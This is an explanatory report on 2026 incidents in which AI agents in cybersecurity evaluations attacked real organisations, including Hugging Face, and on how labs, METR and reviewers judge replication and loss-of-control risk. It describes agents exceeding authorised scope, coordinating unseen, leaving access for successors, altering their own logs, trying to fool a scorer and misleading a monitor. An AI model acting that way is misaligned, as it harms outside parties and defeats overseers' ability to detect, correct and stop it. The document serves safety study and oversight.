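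The asymmetry is less clear for bad conduct. A model that breaks a rule during a test may do so because it thinks nothing is at stake, just as a person may steal in a video game. The test would then overstate how badly the model behaves when it believes the consequences are real. Evaluators still can't dismiss such a result, because models can also mistake real situations for tests. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report from the AI Security Institute about agents that acted on the real internet while repeatedly reasoning that they might be in a simulation.

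## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Nobody designed the tests to produce this conduct, so the incidents provide evidence about propensity that staged experiments can't provide. The incidents are also harder to interpret than staged experiments, because nobody controlled the conditions.

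### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in software to obtain a secret string. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

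Hjalmar Wijk, who drafted the 2023 replication threshold, carried out the investigation with Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt over six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on Sol.

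Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to generate flags without using the specified weakness. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

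OpenAI had never implemented that check. As METR points out, the agents could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had generated.

The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, and the attack began early on 11 July. By that afternoon, agents could run commands on Hugging Face's production systems. They obtained credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

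OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An alert about other activity inside OpenAI had led staff to the evaluation, and they stopped it. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the research model.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team told them they did not need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI paused its cybersecurity evaluations after agents overloaded an internal service, then resumed them on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

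### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The company gave each model a fictional scenario and a target machine, and told it to find a flag. Each model was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, and in each run a single agent actively worked for 10 to 34 hours.

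| Model | What it did | What it took the real systems to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | A copy of the entire internet, until it realised its mistake |
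| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulation, according to most of its written reasoning |

The public software library that hosted Mythos 5's package removed it within an hour. The agent was preparing another when its session timed out. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them.

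Anthropic identified the incidents by searching old transcripts. It found three in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. That search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident in that set, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, with a first pass flagging 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

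The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes an evaluation of 122 runs in which seven models worked on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations.

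In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They have found no resulting real-world harm.

### Long runs and large groups

Anthropic's figure of 10 to 34 hours is the agents' own working time, so it isn't comparable with a time horizon. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its run and spent most of it trying to get its package online, including a long search for an email address and a phone number to register with. The run shows great persistence, but much of the work was not very difficult.

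OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their environment and join the message board. An autonomy evaluation with a small budget may therefore miss misconduct that appears only late in a run.

The biggest difference from existing tests was cooperation. METR's time horizon suites measure agents working individually, whereas the agents at OpenAI divided up the work. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to others. The agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing actions and, after cases of mistaken identity, eventually began signing their messages cryptographically. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

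The agents sometimes coordinated poorly. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR examined. METR is unsure how much cooperating helped the agents and how much it distracted them. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and it supplied all their computing power, which a rogue population would have to find for itself.

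The break-in also bears on the objection that laboratory replication experiments used unrealistically weak targets, because hundreds of agents got far into Hugging Face's real production systems. But the company had shut them out by the third day. The agents had also been conspicuous inside OpenAI, where they caused an outage a week before the attack. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents are much better at technical work than at stealth, although OpenAI's slow response shows that even conspicuous agents can go unstopped for weeks.

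### Harm without replication

Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems was enough to cause this harm, and none of it depended on self-replication. In one of Anthropic's cases, a single agent deleted a company's records. At OpenAI, the agents had little reason to copy their own weights, because the company was already running tens of thousands of agents.

The agents did leave accounts and other material behind, though, and later agents used some of it. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on its internal systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. At the AI Security Institute, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions.

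An agent can pass on its access and knowledge without copying itself. The agent that started OpenAI's main message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which became the group's main coordinator. Zhou and Freeman saw a similar effect in the laboratory, where notes from earlier attempts made a small model more successful. Stopping the running agents may not be enough if their successors can read what they left.

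There is less sign of a drive to survive. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs so that others could learn from the result, including one that agreed to what the group called "permadeath". Some of these agents already thought their tasks were hopeless, so they had little to lose. Still, agents that valued their continued operation above all else would not have volunteered. The task they were trying to complete better explains their efforts to keep access.

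### What the agents believed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face generally understood that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part.

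Claude Opus 4.7 also correctly identified its target as real, but treated the attack as authorised. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A test of whether the model could tell a real system from a simulated one would not have revealed this mistake about permission.

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of an agent that described the real world as a test. In its written reasoning, it clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate instances of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, so the model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the run.

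Anthropic next tested whether the model would have acted differently had it believed the systems were real. It replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package and added evidence that they were real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time.

Only an unambiguous statement worked. When a line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

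Mistaking reality for a test is therefore only part of the explanation. Mythos 5 tended to carry on with whatever it was already doing, and Anthropic thinks this tendency influenced how the model interpreted the evidence. In some tests, a model reads a short transcript and judges whether it is real. Mythos 5 had the ability these tests measure, but they don't measure whether an agent will use it many hours into a task.

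An agent's mistaken belief that its environment is simulated can also mislead the people or software overseeing it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that looks for dangerous conduct in a model's written reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

The testers contributed to the confusion by wrongly telling the models that they had no internet access. More realistic tests might make such confusion more common. Evaluators want simulations that models can't distinguish from real use, but the better a simulation imitates the internet, the more easily a model can mistake the real internet for a simulation.

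An agent can correct the mistake, as the internal research model did. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped its attack as soon as it realised its error. But when Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. AISI cannot yet say when the agents in its own incident understood that their actions were real, and describes its evidence as mixed.

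### Rates and missed cases

The incidents show what agents can do under certain conditions, but provide little information about how often they do it. METR reported only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents but less than 1% of 80,000. Among agents that had already joined the message board, the share was above 90%. These shares are for different groups, and neither can be used to predict what an agent would do on another task.

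Anthropic's searches also don't provide a useful rate. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but in many of those transcripts the agent had no opportunity to do anything similar. The first search found six of the seven runs among 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. A useful rate would count only runs in which an agent had a difficult task and an open route to real systems, and Anthropic has not published one.

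The AI Security Institute's figures come closest to a rate of unsanctioned actions. Nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions (21%), compared with one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). However, the runs were not independent, since some agents reused what an earlier one had left. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed. The institute notes that this error doesn't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

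There have probably been more incidents than are known, since investigators can't read all the transcripts themselves. Anthropic's first search missed a case, and its larger search relied on an automated filter and Claude's judgment. Investigators at OpenAI delegated most of their reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

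Some of the records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different records, but the discrepancy matters because transcripts are the main evidence for what happened.

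### Self-reporting and unusual conditions

Most of the public evidence comes from the organisations whose agents caused the incidents, and first accounts can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its three known incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. It has given METR access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

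METR's investigation at OpenAI was more independent than a company report, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions.

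According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to cover several of these omitted questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The results are hard to apply to ordinary use because the testers had asked the agents to attack computer systems and had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the company's three main incidents. In preliminary tests at OpenAI, compromises of out-of-scope systems fell more than a hundredfold when the agents had the instructions and scaffold that customers use. These are the companies' own results, but they are good reason to expect such incidents to be much rarer in public products.

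They are less reassuring about what happens inside AI companies, where researchers often run models without those safeguards. Agents also sometimes tried to get around restrictions without being told to hack. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and the agent tried to get around its network restrictions. Agents working on another task left each other notes asking for a missing protein database file. OpenAI also found that agents sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around broken tools or missing access, and that out-of-scope probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

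## How developers, institutes and reviewers turn results into risk judgments

A test score or an incident record is not enough on its own to judge how dangerous a model is. AI companies often set a threshold in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that crosses it. Outside assessors use all the evidence they can get to reach conclusions about particular models, and academic reviewers grade the published studies. These groups treat self-replication differently. Two leading companies no longer use it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, although agents have become much better at it.

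### Replication as a trigger

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) required specific safeguards for models that reached a set score on replication tasks. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which pairs a degree of danger with the safeguards it requires. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic defined those signs as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks it developed in consultation with ARC Evals.

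For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to secure the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. Experts would also have to probe the model for catastrophic risks before its release. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities were about to outgrow the security measures in place. The threshold covered anything the model could do after further training and better tools costing less than 1% of the original training budget, so low scores from a weak first attempt at elicitation were not supposed to count as evidence that the model was below it.

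Anthropic meant the trigger as an early warning. The tests assumed that nobody would intervene to stop the model, so a pass would not have shown that an agent could survive outside the laboratory.

The definition had two weaknesses. It equated the ability with a test score, so a model that failed only because of a poor scaffold would have counted as lacking the ability. An aggregate score also depends on what evaluators count. In Google DeepMind's replication tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 25 of 45 milestones (56%) but completed none of the ten challenges. The model would be above a 50% threshold if evaluators scored milestones, but far below it if they scored whole challenges.

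### From trigger to checkpoint to omission

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) removed replication from the list of triggers and set thresholds for weapons and AI research. A model would cross the weapons threshold if it could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross the AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress.

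In this version of Anthropic's policy, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks of two to eight hours. When a model reached it, the company aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, and would then review its list of thresholds and test for the full AI research threshold. Success at replication no longer had any automatic consequence, and Anthropic mentioned it only as an example of another ability that might need similar attention once a model reached the checkpoint. Air and colleagues describe this version as reclassifying replication itself as a "checkpoint", which differs slightly from the policy's wording.

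The phrase "a wide range" doesn't specify a success rate, so it is hard to tell when a model has reached such a checkpoint. On METR's fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.5 would complete about 63% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The model would be roughly at the checkpoint if Anthropic required 50% success, but well short of it at 80%.

Anthropic said it set the AI research threshold because a model that reached it could greatly speed up AI development and bring rapid, unpredictable advances in other abilities, along with their risks. It said it chose its priorities after commissioning research and consulting experts, forecasters and other companies. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the whole revision as a more flexible and nuanced approach.

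Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Air and colleagues, it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. The policy's main sections now cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review, and the notes on ASLs are in an appendix. Version 3.4 (2026), effective from 8 July, has the same structure.

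OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Air and colleagues report that the second version of its Preparedness Framework moved replication from a "tracked" to a "research" category, so it no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model. The research category covers abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has its own capability levels, including the one discussed earlier that requires both situational awareness and stealth.

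More recent developments concern AI research, not replication. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". They also cite a METR assessment from the same month, which found that AI systems are probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The report still cites version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, so replication had probably not returned to the thresholds by November.

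### Did the thresholds fall as ability rose?

Critics see a pattern in which companies relaxed their rules on replication while models were getting better at it. The dates fit.

| Date | Role of replication | Test results from about that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic: 50% success triggers ASL-3 | Agents succeed in 9 of 48 agent-task combinations |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: an example of what might follow a software checkpoint | GPT-4o succeeds in none of 100 trials |
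| 2025 | OpenAI: a research category that does not affect releases | Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of 20 RepliBench task families |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: absent from the ASL-3 thresholds | Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, installs a stand-in model in 81% of the runs it does not refuse |

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that Anthropic had substantially changed the ASL-3 threshold in version 2.0 without explaining why. The commenter also thought the new policy left almost everything open, including the tests, the safeguards and the response to a bad result, and asked why Anthropic needed more flexibility, not less, when it presumably knew more about the risk after a year of experience.

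The dates don't show that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid triggering it. In October 2024 models were still failing replication tests, so a 50% rule probably would not have applied soon. The suspicion is more reasonable for version 3.0, which came out in the same month as a model that was very good at one form of replication. But Palisade did not publish that result until May, and the task it used was not on Anthropic's 2023 list.

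The old trigger may also have been poorly chosen. According to Air and colleagues, a model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of trials in the Fudan experiments, on a machine it was free to use. Few people would say this model needed protection from criminals, particularly since anyone could download it. A model's replication score can pass 50% well before the model could earn money, avoid detection or survive an attempt to remove it. A company might reasonably drop a threshold that gives false alarms.

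Another reply to the critics is that AI research and hacking will become dangerous sooner. Pistillo and colleagues explain why this might be true of AI research. Agents that do a company's research already have an insider's access. If they had unwanted goals, they could influence the training of their successors or sabotage the tests meant to catch them without needing to escape, and each generation could pass the problem on to a more capable one. The incidents of 2026 support a similar argument about hacking, since agents did harm by breaking into other organisations' systems without copying themselves.

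This is a good argument for giving those abilities priority, but not for removing a replication threshold, since a company can have several thresholds at once. Version 2.0 did not set a threshold for hacking either, but put cyber operations on a list for further assessment, partly because the same abilities might help defenders.

If Anthropic already applies ASL-3 security to a model because of weapons risks, removing the replication trigger changes nothing, since the trigger would have required the same security. The removal matters more for a model that is good at acting alone but not at helping people build weapons. The 2023 policy would have required stronger security for such a model once its autonomy score reached a threshold that outsiders knew in advance.

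### From a time horizon to the absence of a threat

Assessors can also reach a conclusion about a particular model without a fixed threshold. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR argued from the model's time horizon that several threats, including rogue replication, were absent, and it stated its assumptions. It reasoned that these threats would require much longer or more complex projects than the time horizon indicated the model could handle.

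METR later put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with a confidence interval that extends to eight hours. Staying hidden for weeks while investigators search for every copy is a far larger task than that. However, a model can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. If GPT-5's success rate fell with task length as gradually as that of Claude Opus 4.5, it would still complete about 20% of tasks that take a person 40 hours. A short horizon is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for threats in which an agent can try again after failing.

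This kind of argument also assumes that the testers brought out the model's real ability, that the model was not sandbagging, and that its skill at the dangerous task is not far ahead of its skill at software. METR can test some of these assumptions, but it has to rely on the company for facts about the model's training.

Palisade's experiments later supported the conclusion about replication, since GPT-5 failed in all 47 runs it did not refuse. But the conclusion soon stopped holding for new models. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5 with a time horizon more than three times as long, usually succeeded at the same task.

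### Means, motive and opportunity

Once models can do most of what a threat requires, assessors have to ask whether the models would do it and whether anything would stop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses this approach to assess whether the agents that AI companies use internally could have started a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without anyone's approval or knowledge. METR judged the agents' means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to the capability, propensity and access that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary for loss of control.

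Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and supervised AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts it could publish, and then wrote the public report. It assessed companies rather than individual models, and plans to repeat the assessments periodically instead of waiting for a product launch. This matters because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

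To judge agents' means, METR combined six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also considered how companies used agents internally, and whether evidence of an ability was missing where one would expect to find it. Internal use is a useful check on benchmarks because an agent that scores well but needs constant help at work is probably less capable than its scores suggest.

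To assess motive, METR relied mainly on incidents from published reports, companies' private disclosures, and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much the agent tried to conceal this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

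METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Pistillo and colleagues describe a result that supports this caution. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Incidents provide evidence of unstaged behaviour, but only when someone notices it.

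METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

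"Plausibly" is a weak word here, and METR did not estimate how likely a rogue deployment was. The limit on robustness is more informative, because it means a company that discovered the deployment and made a serious effort to end it could have done so.

The attack on Hugging Face four months later partly tested this judgment. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so it was not a clear case of a rogue deployment, but hundreds of them then coordinated for days without the company's knowledge. OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening. That is consistent with METR's conclusion, although the agents mostly ran on a newer model that METR had not assessed in the spring. The bigger problem was how long OpenAI took to notice, because even a deployment that couldn't withstand a determined shutdown effort can keep running until someone starts one.

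Any participating company could have left the project without public notice before approving the use of its private information, and METR allowed redactions that it did not consider important to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the result, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In return, no company could veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR stands by its conclusions. Readers can use them to judge the leading companies as a group, but not to work out which company has the greatest risk.

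### Grading the published evidence

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues examined how good the published evidence for loss of control is. They chose eight properties that threat models treat as important and found 19 empirical studies of them. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs to assess.

Three of the researchers independently scored each pair for construct, content and external validity, as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". The majority score counted. They then turned the three scores into a verdict on the study:

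- If any score was insufficient, the study was "speculative".
- If at least two scores were reasonable and none was insufficient, the study was "highly plausible" evidence when it found the property and "highly implausible" evidence when it did not.
- In all other cases, the study was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" evidence.

To reach a verdict on a property, the researchers compared the studies on each side. They called a property speculative if weak evidence for and against it was roughly balanced. They also estimated how stricter or more lenient raters might have changed each verdict.

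| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended goal that fitted the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
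| Reward hacking (exploiting errors in the training reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Plausible" in this table describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Uuk and colleagues summarise loss of control as "weakly plausible" because no property received a stronger verdict in its favour. They did not calculate that summary from the eight verdicts, since nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine.

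METR ran two of the three agency studies. Uuk and colleagues rated its original time-horizon study as weak evidence for agency, and its comparison of time horizons across fields as speculative because of doubts about what it measured. They accept that agents can complete long technical tasks alone, but note that none of the studies tested whether this ability extends to dangerous work.

The two replication studies, the Fudan experiments and RepliBench, both received a reasonable score for construct validity and a caution on the other two criteria. The Fudan experiments found that models could copy themselves, while RepliBench found that they still failed at some of the necessary steps, so the two findings offset each other.

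The six studies of situational awareness were split three to three. The deciding study was Phuong and colleagues' set of agent tasks, which the models of the time failed. It was the only study of any property to receive a "highly" verdict.

Strategic deception had the broadest support and was the only property that remained at least weakly plausible under stricter scoring. But most of the deception studies told the model to pursue a goal that conflicted with honesty, or strongly guided it towards one. The self-preservation studies had a similar fault. In one, harmful action was the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the model might have been solving the problem it was given rather than trying to preserve itself.

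### How much depends on the scoring

Some of these verdicts depend on very few votes. One of the three raters considered the content validity of both replication studies insufficient. If a second rater had agreed about RepliBench alone, RepliBench would have become speculative and the Fudan study would have made replication weakly plausible. If a second rater had agreed about the Fudan study alone, replication would have become weakly implausible. The "speculative" verdict is therefore a fair but imprecise indication of how unsettled the evidence was.

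The verdict on situational awareness is even less stable. It is the only one that changes direction between the strict and lenient versions, and the researchers' first priority is to measure this property better. Phuong and colleagues' study was scored reasonable for construct and content validity by two votes to one. If one vote on either score had changed, the study would have been only weak evidence, leaving three weak studies against situational awareness and two in favour. That is close to the balance at which the researchers' rules class a property as speculative.

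All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, two of the three agreed on 29, and all three differed on the remaining one. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.24, usually called fair. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, and 78.7% of all ratings were "proceed with caution". A measure designed for such cases gave 0.67. The raters' judgments were not completely independent of one another because they also saw lists of possible weaknesses that AI models had drawn up, although the models assigned no scores.

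The published rules don't match the results in at least one case. A property can be rated highly plausible only if no study provides even weak evidence against it. One study does provide such evidence against strategic deception, yet the property becomes highly plausible under lenient scoring.

The same rule will cause more trouble as models improve. RepliBench found that certain models in early 2025 could not do every step of replication. Under the rules, that finding would prevent replication from ever being judged highly plausible, even if a later model succeeded in a very rigorous test. But a failure by Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not contradict a success by a model released a year later. A review of fast-changing systems should compare results for models from the same period, or let newer results replace older ones.

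### What newer studies would change

The review covers models available up to mid-2025, and the researchers stopped looking for studies in August of that year. They describe those models as one generation behind the frontier, but the gap was already larger by October 2026, since Anthropic alone had released Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 after Opus 4.

Newer studies would probably change the replication verdict. If Palisade's and Anthropic's experiments received the same scores as the Fudan study, three studies would support replication and one would count against it, which should change the verdict to weakly plausible. The Fudan result and RepliBench also conflict less than the scoring implies, because RepliBench included harder steps. A regulator would learn more from separate verdicts on installing a copy, obtaining resources and surviving removal than from a single verdict on replication.

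The earlier judgment about situational awareness is just as outdated. The evidence was mostly negative until Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably solved some of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, and it is now mixed.

Some of the review's other findings don't depend on the date. None of the 25 assessments earned a reasonable score for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suggest that a high score may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties, because researchers can't release a replicating agent onto the internet. Assessments could still earn a "highly" verdict, though, because the rules require only two reasonable scores out of three. Seven assessments had reasonable construct validity, but only Phuong and colleagues' awareness study also had reasonable content validity. The other six could also have reached a "highly" verdict if they had covered their property more fully. Researchers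 can do that in a laboratory, for example by testing replication with identity checks, limited money and defenders in the same experiment.

The choice of studies may also have affected the result. Uuk and colleagues prioritised influential work, which tends to report striking misbehaviour because null results get less attention. They point out that even with this bias, the studies gave only weak support for loss of control. This is a fair point about staged experiments, but the review predates the incidents of 2026, in which agents acted against real organisations although no one had designed a test of misconduct.

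### The international report and the European duty

In February, Bengio and colleagues concluded in the International AI Safety Report 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. METR's finding about the same period sounds more alarming but is compatible with this conclusion, because a small rogue deployment that a company can shut down is much less serious than a lasting loss of control.

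Uuk and colleagues' judgment of "weakly plausible" would be correct for poorly tested models whether they were harmless or dangerous, so it would be a mistake to read it as a low estimate of the risk. The researchers describe their review as a baseline for monitoring, not as a limit on how large the risk could be.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides companies in complying with the EU's AI Act, covers loss of control even though the evidence is still unsettled. According to Uuk and colleagues, the code lists it as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess and mitigate. A company that follows the code therefore has to consider loss of control even if its own safety policy has no replication threshold.

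Such an assessment can vary in thoroughness, and regulators have to decide how much evidence to demand. Uuk and colleagues warn against holding every risk to the same standard. Testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon is comparatively simple. Loss of control would involve several abilities and propensities acting together, so the evidence for it may look weaker even when the danger is just as great. The researchers recommend more realistic tests, independent evaluators and a system for reporting incidents. They caution that incident reports cannot be the main safeguard against the worst cases, because people might fail to detect a severe loss of control or be unable to reverse it.
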